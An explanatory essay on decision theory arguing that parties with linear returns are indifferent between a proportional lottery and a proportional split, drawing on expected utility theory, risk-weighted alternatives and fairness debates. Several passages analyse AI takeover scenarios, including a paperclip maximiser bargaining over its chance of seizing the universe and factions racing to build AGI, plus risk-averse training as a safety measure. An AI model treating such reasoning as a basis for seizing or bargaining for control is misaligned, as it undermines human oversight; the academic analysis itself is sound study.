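# Why risk-neutral parties are indifferent between a proportional lottery and an equal split

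## Chances, shares and attitudes to risk

When two parties with equal claims want the same resources for different ends, they can toss a fair coin and let the winner take everything, or they can take half each. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, each party's choice depends on how much better it finds it to have more. A party for whom twice the resources are always twice as good is indifferent, because a 50 percent chance of everything is worth exactly as much to it as half of everything for certain. People often say that such a party will favour the coin, but a strict preference either way needs some further cause.

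The parties can also be moral theories in which one person has some confidence. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes an investment banker who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has 60 percent confidence in a moral theory that ranks global health charities first and 40 percent confidence in one that ranks help for future generations first. She could divide the money 60 to 40, or hold a draw with the same odds and send all of it to the winning cause.

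Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering inside them. Whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, can impose its values on all the space that its descendants can reach. The race works like a lottery, though nobody designed it as one, and each side has an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, the race is worth 50 to each, so a settlement has to offer each side at least 50.

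A single AI system can also face the problem if it serves people who disagree. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, defines a principal as whoever an agent acts for and answers to, such as a user, team or organisation. When independent principals have conflicting aims and none has authority over the others, they have to reach an agreement, follow a policy they accepted beforehand, or go to an arbiter they all recognise. The policy could be a coin toss or an equal division.

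Another approach is to add up everyone's payoffs and pick the strategy with the largest sum. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) uses this as its benchmark for one AI agent with several principals. But adding requires a common scale, and there may not be one. If utility only measures a person's own preferences, nothing makes Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. The choice between a coin flip and a division avoids this problem, since each party only has to compare its own prospects under the two options.

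### The lottery and the split

Claims are often unequal. Suppose three parties have claims of 50, 30 and 20 percent on 100 star systems. A proportional lottery gives all 100 systems to one party in a single draw, and the parties' chances of winning are 50, 30 and 20 percent. A proportional split gives them 50, 30 and 20 systems for certain. Each party expects the same number of systems either way, since a 20 percent chance of 100 systems averages out at 20. But the lottery leaves the smallest party with an 80 percent chance of getting nothing.

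Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision, call the lottery random dictatorship. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) defines the basic version, which picks an agent uniformly at random and returns that agent's favourite alternative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies a weighted version to AI systems that affect many people. The designer sets each person's weight in advance, draws one person according to those weights, and deploys the system that suits that person best. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then an honest report gets them the system that suits them best.

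Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is linear in some list of features of what the system does. Under that assumption, the designer can replace the lottery with one fixed model whose answers vary at random, and every person's expected welfare will be the same, exactly or as closely as the designer likes. Utility only has to be linear in the chosen features, and the designer can add features to capture nonlinear preferences, so the result is not evidence that people find twice the money twice as good.

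They also note that the designer could draw a new person for each query instead of choosing one person permanently. This leaves expected welfare unchanged but removes almost all of the risk. Someone with a weight of 50 percent who sees 1,000 equally important queries will get their way on about 500 of them, and almost never on fewer than 450. A long run of small draws therefore comes close to a split. A race for control of the future would be a much riskier gamble because it would be a single draw for everything.

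Researchers on public budgets also convert freely between chances and shares. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* (2020), the probability of an option can stand for the fraction of a budget that it receives. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) makes the same translation but warns that the two settings have different goals. A random choice ends with one winner, so it seems desirable to leave as little as possible to chance, whereas fairness in budgeting usually means spreading the money so that every voter gets something. The numbers 50, 30 and 20 can describe either arrangement, but people who judge the result after the draw will see one winner in the first case and three funded options in the second.

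### Resources, value and utility

Arguments about these gambles go wrong easily because three different quantities can all pass under the name of "how much" a party gets.

Resources are things such as dollars, computing power and galaxies. Value is what a party thinks it can achieve with its resources, such as paperclips made or happy lives lived. Utility, in the sense John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s, is a number that represents the party's preferences between gambles.

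The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one outcome has utility 8 and another has utility 4, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 6. According to expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Modica (2025), in *Notes on Decisions Under Risk*, derives utilities from choices, using the example of a patient with throat cancer who must pick between surgery and radiotherapy. If a normal voice has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the utility of living with an artificial voice is the probability p that makes the patient indifferent between an artificial voice for certain and a gamble with chance p of a normal voice and chance 1 − p of death. With the cure rates in the example, radiotherapy is the better choice for any patient whose p is below about 0.95.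 The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each changes no decision.

The spacing between utilities can change which choice is best, even when their ranking stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. The walker prefers being dry with free hands to being dry with an umbrella, and prefers either to being wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it at home has 4.4.

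Because utility is measured this way, every expected-utility maximiser is neutral toward risk in utility. By definition, an outcome has utility 0.5 if the party is indifferent between getting it for certain and a fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 0 and 1. Neutrality toward risk in resources, such as dollars or galaxies, is a separate, substantive property, which a party can lack while obeying every rule of the theory.

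*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives an extreme case. It proposes training AI systems whose utility for a wealth of w dollars is close to u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w). This curve rises quickly and then flattens just under 1. An AI with this utility function prefers $40 for certain (utility 0.33) to an even chance of $100 (expected utility 0.32), although the gamble pays $50 on average. It also prefers a 51 percent chance of about $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe, because its utility cannot exceed 1 and $394 already gives it 0.98. Most people would find that choice absurd, but it violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

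Forethought also warns against treating utility as a measure of desire or effort. Suppose an AI gains more utility from going from $10 to $11 than from going from $1,000 to $1,001. This means only that it prefers a coin toss between $11 and $1,000 to one between $10 and $1,001. It doesn't show how hard the AI will work for the extra dollar.

An AI developer can even choose an agent's attitude to risk. The character descriptions in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) give an AI agent a similar exponential utility over its own money, with a default coefficient of 0.01 per dollar that its developers or operator may change. With a user's money, the agent follows the user's attitude to risk. It can therefore be risk-averse with its own money and risk-neutral with a user's, which would be impossible if rationality alone determined the attitude.

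### Linear, diminishing and increasing returns

We can compare a lottery with a split using a value function, u(s), which gives how good it is for a party to control a share s of the resources. It runs from u(0) = 0 for nothing to u(1) = 1 for everything. The party maximises the expected value of u, so u reflects both its view of what resources can achieve and its attitude to gambling over those achievements. Forethought's *better futures*, a series on what would make the long-run future go well, scales the value of whole futures in the same way. It assigns 0 to extinction, 1 to one of the best futures that humanity could feasibly reach, and 0.5 to a future exactly as good as an even gamble between those two.

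Writing u as a function of s alone assumes that a party does not care what the others do with the rest. This assumption fails for Tomasik's animal welfarists, who would care a great deal about the habitats on the other side of the border.

Returns are linear when value grows in proportion to the share s, as with u(s) = s. They diminish when each further unit adds less value than the one before, as with the square root of s, and increase when each further unit adds more, as with s squared.

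| Value function | Returns | Half for certain | Coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | linear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| square root of s | diminishing | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| s squared | increasing | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last column is the same in every row because the coin produces only everything or nothing, and all three parties assign the same values to those two outcomes. They disagree about the value of a half share, so whether each prefers the coin or the equal split depends on the shape of its utility curve between the endpoints.

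The parties also differ in their certainty equivalents, the sure share that each values exactly as much as the toss. With linear returns that share is one half. The square-root party would accept a quarter of the resources in place of the toss, and the squared party would require about 71 percent. Economists would call the linear party risk-neutral in resources because it values the gamble and its average amount for certain equally, the square-root party risk-averse because it prefers the certain amount, and the squared party risk-loving because it prefers the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser is risk-neutral in resources exactly when its returns are linear.

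The same pattern holds when the weights are unequal. For a party with a weight of 20 percent, the lottery is worth 0.2 on all three curves, while a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.2, 0.45 or 0.04, depending on the curve.

Diminishing returns are familiar from ordinary life. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but that a pauper could not, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to the pauper than the rest.

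### Who might have linear returns

A total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard candidate for a risk-neutral party, because two galaxies can hold about twice as many flourishing lives as one. Forethought's *better futures* series treats total utilitarianism as the paradigm of a linear view, but only as an approximation, because practical facts may cause increasing or diminishing returns at some scales. For example, a first settlement might have fixed costs that the thousandth does not. The approximation should be good at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere.

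Counting every life equally does not determine a party's attitude to risk, however. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a short summary of the same work, gives "risk-neutral total utilitarianism" as its example, and "risk-neutral" is needed because the sum of wellbeing ranks outcomes but not gambles over them. Someone could hold that two billion happy lives are twice as good as one billion and still prefer a sure billion to a coin toss for slightly more than two billion. Such a person's utility is not linear in resources, even though the value they assign to outcomes is.

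The example of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, depends on the same two conditions. Forethought stipulates that the AI cares only about the expected number of paperclips and that each unit of resources always yields the same number of them. If this AI has a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe, no offer smaller than half the universe will persuade it to cooperate. If either condition fails, the smallest share it would accept can change. For instance, if the AI could use the most iron-rich planets first, its returns would diminish even though its attitude to paperclips stayed the same.

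A firm that maximises expected profit is a more familiar candidate for a risk-neutral party. Modica notes that economists commonly assume firms are risk-neutral, but that risk neutrality over money has an awkward consequence. A bet that pays 2 euros with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on without end has an infinite expected payout. A risk-neutral chooser should therefore prefer it to any sure sum, even 10 billion euros, though hardly anyone would. This bet cannot be built from shares of a fixed stock of resources, because it needs unlimited prizes and no share can exceed the whole.

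## What linear returns imply

A party with linear returns values the lottery and the split equally, whatever the odds and however many rivals it has, as long as a few conditions hold.

### Why the options tie

Suppose a party's value function is the straight line u(s) = a + bs. Here a is the value of getting nothing, and b, a positive number, is how much better it is to get everything. In a proportional lottery the party gets everything with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p, so the expected value is

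p(a + b) + (1 − p)a = a + bp.

In a proportional split, the party gets the share p for certain, so its utility is u(p) = a + bp. This equals its expected utility from the proportional lottery for any a, b and p.

Suppose a party has a 20 percent claim on 100 star systems, and each system it gets adds 1 to the value of its outcome. If getting nothing is worth 0, the lottery and the split are both worth 20. If getting nothing is a disaster worth −50, both are worth −30. A linear party that dreads getting nothing still has no reason to prefer the split, because a guaranteed 20 systems is 80 percent of the way from the best outcome to the disaster.

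The proof multiplies the value of winning by the chance of winning, as every expected-utility maximiser does. It then equates a fifth of the value of everything with the value of a fifth of everything, which is valid only for a party with linear returns. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives an example that shows the difference between these steps. Someone who likes a bottle of red wine exactly as much as a steak should not care whether they have a two-thirds chance of the wine and a one-third chance of the steak, or the reverse. But they may well care whether dinner is two-thirds of the bottle with a third of the steak, or the reverse, because they will consume both portions together. A party with linear returns would be indifferent in both cases.

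A party with linear returns can compare the lottery and the split using only its own percentage. If three parties have claims of 50, 30 and 20 percent, each linear party among them is indifferent, even if the other two have diminishing returns and strongly prefer to divide. The result also holds when the weights are unfair. A party that deserves half but has a weight of 1 percent will think the lottery and the split equally unjust and equally bad.

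The lottery can also divide the resources into pieces of any size and hold a separate draw for each, with the same probability p of winning every time. The party's expected winnings are a fraction p of each piece, and therefore of the total, so the package is still worth a + bp. A party with linear returns is indifferent to the number of draws, even though many small draws come close to a split.

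Parties whose returns are not linear do care how the resources are allocated, and they value a few medium-sized draws somewhere between a single draw for everything and a guaranteed share. Suppose a party with a 20 percent claim faces two independent draws, each for half of the resources. If its value is the square root of its share, the two draws are worth about 0.27 to it, compared with 0.2 for a single draw and 0.45 for a guaranteed fifth. If its value is the square of its share, the two draws are worth 0.12, compared with 0.2 for a single draw and 0.04 for a guaranteed fifth.

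An equal split is a combination of two bets, one that pays half the resources if a coin lands heads and one that pays half if it lands tails. The bets hedge each other, so whoever holds both gets half for certain. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2024) studies mixtures of equally good gambles that pay off in opposite circumstances. It proves that an expected-utility maximiser with a continuous utility function always likes such a mixture at least as much as the gambles it combines exactly when the function is concave, which includes linear functions. In the limiting case of linear utility, a party would not give up any resources for the hedge, even though it removes all the risk.

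### Odds as a smaller future

Tomasik states the result for value systems that are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. In his example, one faction wants to maximise eudaimonia, or flourishing, and the other wants to maximise paperclips. The eudaimonia faction wins with probability p. If it is risk-neutral, then

expected utility = p × utility(resources if it wins) = utility(p × resources if it wins).

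We can therefore analyse the race as though each faction already owned a share of the future, p for one and 1 − p for the other. The equation omits the faction's utility from losing, which is harmless only if that utility is 0. If it is some other value a, we have to add (1 − p)a to the middle expression to make the two sides equal again.

After the race, one faction will own everything. But a faction with linear returns values its chance of winning as much as a guaranteed share of the same size, so it should not accept a smaller share in a settlement. The factions' chances add up to 100 percent, and so do their shares. If they have nothing to trade, they can therefore agree only on a division that gives each faction a share equal to its chance of winning.

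Tomasik gives the example of a paperclip maximiser with twice as much power as a staple maximiser, where neither wants any of what the other makes. He notes that if both are risk-neutral, they are indifferent between a guaranteed division of two-thirds to one-third and a contest with the same odds, so a compromise offers neither a strict gain. If the staple maximiser holds out for 34 percent, the paperclip maximiser is left with 66 percent, which is worse for it than a two-thirds chance of everything. Tomasik's essay argues at length for compromise, but for a pair like this the argument has to rest on some other gain, such as the resources saved by not fighting.

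### The line between two victories

A graph also shows why the parties are indifferent. One party's value is on the horizontal axis and the other's is on the vertical axis, each running from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Total victory for the first party is the point (1, 0), and total victory for the second is (0, 1). If each party's value is linear in its share, a split that gives the first party 30 percent and a lottery that gives it a 30 percent chance of everything are both the point (0.3, 0.7). As the percentage runs from 0 to 100, the splits and the lotteries trace the same straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

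No agreement can reach a point above this line if the parties want incompatible things and the resources are uniform. Each unit of resources then serves at most one party, and neither party has a favourite region that the other would happily give up, so their values cannot add up to more than 1. Any waste puts the parties below the line. If we measure one party's value in different units, the line tilts but stays straight. With three parties, it becomes a flat triangle whose corners are the three total victories, and splits and lotteries both fill the whole triangle.

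Tomasik plots the expected payoffs from a race to win as the same straight line, and the payoffs from compromise as a curve above it. In his sample formula for deep ecologists and animal welfarists, with payoffs scored from 0 to 100, a compromise that gives the welfarists 50 gives the ecologists 75, while the race gives each side an expected 50. Compromise does better because each side can secure what it cares about most and concede what it cares about least. Two parties with linear returns, incompatible aims and uniform resources cannot make such a trade.

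### The chord test

A test for any value function, straight or curved, follows from the same picture of a line between two endpoints. Draw the graph of u and join its two ends, u(0) and u(1), with a straight line, called a chord. The height of the chord at p is the value of the lottery, and the height of the graph at p is the value of the split. A party strictly prefers the lottery exactly when the graph lies below the chord at p, that is, when

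u(p) < p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0).

If the graph lies above the chord, the party strictly prefers the split, and if they meet, it is indifferent.

The chord test uses only three points, so we don't need to know the party's attitude to risk in general. It checks one pair of outcomes, getting nothing and getting everything, at one weight. Principi and colleagues define a concave utility function as one that satisfies an inequality of this kind for every pair of outcomes and every weight between them.

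Suppose a party's utility from a share s of the resources is u(s) = 3s² − 2s³, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. With a weight of 50 percent, the party is indifferent between the lottery and the split, because half of the resources is worth exactly 0.5 to it. With a weight of 20 percent it prefers the lottery, since a sure fifth is worth only about 0.10. With a weight of 80 percent it prefers the split, which is worth about 0.90. If two such parties have weights of 80 and 20 percent, the stronger one wants to divide the resources and the weaker one wants to draw lots. If they have equal weights, both are indifferent, and an observer could easily mistake them for parties with linear returns, because only indifference at every weight shows that returns are linear.

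With several draws, we need to know the party's utility at more points for the test, because the party can end up with an intermediate share. For example, if there are two draws for half of the resources each, we also need to know u(0.5).

### Conditions for the tie

The proof assumes that the party expects the same share either way. If the expected shares differ, a party with linear returns prefers the larger one, regardless of risk. It prefers a 51 percent chance of everything to a sure half, and a sure 51 percent to a coin toss for everything.

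Parties may also disagree about the odds. Tomasik suggests this as one reason why animals and nations fight when they could divide the prize according to each side's chances. If two equally matched rivals each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, each will demand 60 percent, and no division can satisfy both. A coin toss avoids this problem because both sides know its odds.

The proof also assumes that the total is the same whichever method the parties use. Fighting can destroy resources, dividing them can waste some, and trade can make the same resources worth more. A party with linear returns values these losses and gains in proportion to their size.

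The parties also have to honour the lottery's result. Suppose Alice can force a second toss if she loses a fair one, but Bob cannot. Her chance of winning is then 75 percent, and Bob should prefer a sure half to his 25 percent chance. The parties have to honour a split too, and for much longer than the result of a draw. Tomasik imagines a congress of factions from across the Virgo Supercluster, where messages would take 55 million years each way from the most distant regions, and he doubts that anyone could check whether a distant galaxy was keeping its side of a bargain. He expects agreements to be especially hard to maintain if one faction already controls everything and faces no opposition.

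Finally, the party must not care about the method itself. A party that enjoys winning for its own sake, hates suspense or thinks lotteries are unfair cares about more than the share it ends up with. The two options are otherwise exactly equal in value, so even a slight preference of this kind would make it favor one.

### When the total is uncertain

Uncertainty about how many star systems a civilisation could eventually reach does not by itself break the indifference. Suppose the total will be either 100 or 300 systems with equal probability, for an average of 200. A party that gets every system if it wins a fair coin toss expects 100 systems, and so does a party guaranteed half of them. This requires the party's utility to be linear in the number of systems and the result of the toss to be independent of the total.

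A risk-neutral party with even overall odds prefers the contest to an equal split if it is more likely to win when the total is larger. Suppose Alice builds better long-range ships than Bob, and 100 or 300 systems are equally likely to be within reach. She has a 40 percent chance of winning if the total is 100 and a 60 percent chance if it is 300. Her overall chance is still 50 percent, but she expects 110 systems from the contest (half of 40 plus half of 180) and 100 from an equal split. Bob expects only 90 from the contest, so he prefers the split. In general, a party's expected winnings equal its overall chance of winning times the average total, plus the covariance between winning and the total, which measures how much the two vary together.

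Alice and Bob can restore the tie by making the shares depend on the total as well. If they agree that she gets 40 percent of a small total and 60 percent of a large one, the split also gives her an average of 110.

### Linear value without indifference

Every calculation so far has multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability. Some decision theorists think reasonable people may evaluate lotteries differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

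The best-known alternative is the risk-weighted expected utility theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* she argues that people who follow it are rational and that expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences. The theory gives each person a risk function R, which turns a probability into a weight, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. For a lottery between everything and nothing, the value is

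u(0) + R(p)[u(1) − u(0)].

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², a 50 percent chance counts as only 25 percent. A party with this risk function and linear value would prefer 30 star systems for certain to a 50 percent chance of 100, since the gamble is worth only 25 systems to it. It would prefer the proportional split to the proportional lottery at any weight strictly between 0 and 1.

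The objection accepts that the party's value is linear but rejects the step in the proof that multiplies by probabilities. The party's choices can be hard to distinguish from those of a party with diminishing returns. An expected-utility maximiser whose value is the square root of its share would accept a sure share of p² in place of a chance p of everything, and so would the linear party with R(p) = p². Choices between sure shares and all-or-nothing lotteries therefore can't show which of the two has diminishing returns.

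Defenders of expected utility have a general strategy for handling such cases. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) redescribes the outcomes so that we can treat anyone who follows the risk-weighted rule as maximising expected value. For example, we could distinguish "everything, won at even odds" from "everything, for certain" and give the first a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 1. An even chance of the first, with nothing otherwise, is then worth 0.25, as the risk-weighted rule requires. But a party described this way cares how it came by its resources. The value it assigns to an outcome no longer depends on its share alone, so the proof of indifference does not apply to it.

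Buchak rejects this treatment, and the dispute extends beyond the question of description. According to her, Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, and Briggs adds that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Pettigrew's *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020) defends the orthodox theory against its rivals, focusing on preferences that seem to reflect sensitivity to risk.

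A more concrete difficulty is that risk-weighted theory violates Betweenness, the requirement that a person who ranks two options equally be indifferent to choosing between them at random. According to *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), a sensible person should meet this requirement. The linear party with R(p) = p², for example, is indifferent between a sure quarter of the resources and a coin toss for everything. If another coin decides which of the two it gets, it ends up with nothing a quarter of the time, a quarter of the resources half the time, and everything a quarter of the time. The risk-weighted value of this arrangement is 0.25 × R(0.75) + 0.75 × R(0.25) = 0.1875. The party values each option at 0.25, so it would give up resources to avoid picking between them at random.

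That is a strange preference to defend, though this doesn't show that expected utility theory is right. *Rational risk‐aversion* also criticises expected utility theory for forbidding many reasonable preferences, and recommends a different alternative, weighted-linear utility theory. Work on the risk-weighted approach continues, for instance in Easwaran (2026), *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

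Abandoning the orthodox rule need not favour the split. Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, argues that people may reasonably value extra chances of a good more when their chances are low. This violates the orthodox rule, under which the step from a quarter chance to a half chance is worth as much as the step from a half to three-quarters. Bradley points out that attitudes to a good are logically independent of attitudes to chances of getting it, so someone could be risk-neutral about money and still value chances of money at a diminishing rate. If a party with linear returns values a chance p of everything at the square root of p, an even chance is worth about 0.71 to it and a sure half only 0.5, so it prefers the lottery.

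Bradley's evidence comes from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both choices. Bradley simplifies the puzzle by supposing that the other 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. A bet on red then has a one-third chance of winning in either case, while a bet on black has a two-thirds chance if the 60 balls are black and no chance if they are yellow. Both choices make sense if each additional one-third chance of winning is worth less than the one before.

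Ellsberg's own explanation, that people dislike unknown probabilities, fits these choices just as well. Bradley thinks the evidence on losses favours his account, because people don't show the same pattern when betting on losses, but he describes the data as sparse. The experiments also used small sums that nobody offered to divide, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would choose between a share of the future and a chance at all of it.

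### Whether a fair draw has value of its own

The other objection to indifference is about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. His social planner therefore values people's utilities linearly, much as a linear party values resources, and is indifferent in the same way.

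Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal discuss. A government has one indivisible good to give to A or B, whose interests count equally. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. If it is equally good for A or B to have it, Harsanyi's planner must be indifferent between the two policies, since one person gets it either way. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

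The intuition that drawing lots can be fairer than choosing directly has a long history. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's axioms to capture this intuition. Their planner strictly prefers an even draw whenever two options are equally good for society but some people prefer one and some the other, and the resulting measure of welfare is a quadratic function of people's utilities.

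Harsanyi objected to Diamond that if a toss is fairer than a gift, the same reasoning seems to recommend another toss after A wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that A and B no longer have equal claims once they have both had their chance, and a planner who remembers this will carry out the result.

They illustrate the reply with two people who must share one unit of health and two units of money. Each person would gain 10 from the health, 2 from one unit of money and 3 from two. Welfare is the product of the two people's utilities, so the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If A wins the health, A has 12 and B has 2. A planner who forgets the toss would now prefer to give B all the money, because 10 times 3 is more than 12 times 2. A planner who takes into account that B had a chance at the health keeps to the plan. The planner's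 values must therefore include the memory of the toss, which is consistent but departs further from orthodox theory than simply liking coin tosses.

Harsanyi also asked why an artificial lottery should be fairer than the natural one that determines people's talents at birth. Epstein and Segal agree with him that the state shouldn't randomly reshuffle everyone's genes. They think everyone may already have had a chance in the natural lottery, in which case a second draw could be pointless or even harmful.

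Diamond's example compares a draw with an outright gift because the good is indivisible. When the parties can divide the resources, fairness may favor a division over a draw. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, consider a compromise that two people each find as good as an even chance of the prize. They ask how an impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of being either person, would rank the compromise against the draw. An observer who averages people's expected utilities is indifferent, even after adjusting those utilities to reflect a concern for fair chances. An observer who dislikes inequality after the draw prefers the compromise, because the draw always leaves one person with the prize and the other without it.

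Suppose each person values winning at 1, losing at 0 and an equal split at 0.5. An observer measures equality by averaging the square roots of the two utilities and squaring the result. The equal split scores 0.5, and the lottery scores 0.25 whichever person wins. Two parties with linear returns who cared about fairness in this sense would split the resources, even though each is indifferent when considering only its own share.

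Expected utility theory can accommodate concerns about fairness by redescribing the outcomes, as it can with attitudes to risk. Bradley reports the philosopher John Broome's proposal that being treated unfairly is a harm and so belongs in the description of what happens to a person. "A gets the good after a fair toss" is then a better outcome than "A gets the good because an official picked A". Schwarz makes a similar point in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* about a mother who prefers to be fair when she gives a treat to one of her children. She seems to violate expected utility theory only if we assume that utility depends on material goods alone.

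One difficulty is that the fairness of a result depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The standard theory assumes that any outcome could occur in any circumstances, which isn't true of an outcome such as "won a fair toss". Bradley thinks theorists can fix this by explicitly representing what would have happened otherwise.

Bradley also offers utilitarians another explanation of why draws are good. If Ann and Bob both value a chance at the square root of its probability, an even draw is worth about 0.71 to each of them, or 1.41 in total, while giving the good to either of them outright is worth only 1. By the same reasoning, the draw should be uneven when people value chances differently. If Ann values a chance at the square root of its probability and Bob values it at the probability itself, the best draw gives Ann a quarter of the chances and Bob three-quarters.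 Bradley acknowledges that this seems to reward people for an attitude that has no moral relevance.

All these replies keep expected utility theory by letting a party value more than its share of the resources. A party that values fair treatment can then strictly prefer whichever method it thinks fairer, even if each extra star system is worth the same to it as the last. A paperclip maximiser does not value fair treatment, so fairness gives it no reason to favour either method.

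## Why linear returns are often said to favour gambling

In an interview with Adam Ford in March 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that an agent with insatiable values "would be willing" to gamble the world on a 50 percent chance of doubling it. An agent's values are insatiable if it always has a use for more resources. On the interview's page, Ford calculates the gamble's expected value as 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Keeping the world is also worth 1, so the agent is indifferent.

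The doubling bet is the same as the choice between a coin toss and an equal split. If we call the doubled world "everything", the present world is half of it, and the agent can either keep that half or toss a coin for the whole.

A linear agent is indifferent between a fair lottery and a fair split, but there is a serious case for expecting it to gamble. Almost anyone else would refuse to stake one world on a fair toss for two, because a second world would add much less to their lives than losing the first would take away. A linear agent lacks that reason for refusing. Exact ties are also rare in practice, and if the odds are even slightly better than fair, a linear agent will stake everything it has. Others should therefore expect it to gamble in some situations where most people would settle, which matters a great deal to whoever is on the other side of the bet.

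### Satiable and insatiable values

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use the term "resource-satiable" for values that a rich enough society could fulfil with a minute fraction of its resources, such as a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. That would cost more than the world produces today, but if the economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of output would pay for it. They argue that in a very rich future it matters most that such values get some share at all. An extremely rich state can transform the lives of the world's poor by giving them 0.1 percent of its income, and raising the figure to 10 percent might add little.

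The idea also appears earlier in Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), where a paperclip maximiser controls 100 billion galaxies. Bostrom describes how a slight additional motive might lead it to set aside a thousand of them for people. This would reduce the number of paperclips it could make by only one hundred-millionth, but he thinks it would do people a lot of good because parts of human values are highly resource-satiable.

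A party with satiable values should take the split. If 1 percent of the resources gives it 95 percent of the value it would get from having all of them, a sure half is worth at least 95 percent of that value, while a coin toss for everything is worth 50 percent.

Insatiable values need not be linear, however. An agent whose value is the square root of its resources always wants more, without limit, but it would refuse Bostrom's bet, since a 50 percent chance of two worlds is worth about 0.71 to it and one world is worth 1. An agent whose value is the logarithm of its resources gains the same amount from each doubling, so it is also insatiable, but it would refuse any bet with any risk of leaving it with nothing.

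In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives another example, drawing on work that she credits mostly to Carl Shulman. She imagines an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number n. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 percent chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough to reach the maximum. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI takes the 10 percent chance.

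If n is far larger than that, the AI may become cautious again. Suppose there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that undiscovered physics, such as wormholes, would give access to vastly more than 10^20 times the resources we know of. The AI's expected number of copies then depends almost entirely on that possibility, so it should devote its resources to physics experiments. Controlling the whole universe wouldn't let it do a trillion times as much useful physics as controlling a trillionth of it, so returns to ordinary resources diminish.

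Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, concludes that most utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. The wormhole argument only weakly supports so broad a claim, because it depends on an agent letting tiny probabilities dominate its plans. But if Shulman is right, agents with truly linear returns are rarer than agents with insatiable values, and many agents with insatiable values would much prefer the equal split to the lottery.

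### The effect of a small edge

A well-known statement of risk neutrality about the whole world comes from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a Benthamite, a kind of total utilitarian, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would keep playing.

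One round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, so a linear party should play. The same reasoning applies to every later round. After ten rounds there is about a 0.12 percent chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing is left, so the average is 1.22 Earths. Cowen objected that repeated play would almost certainly end in "nonexistence", and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

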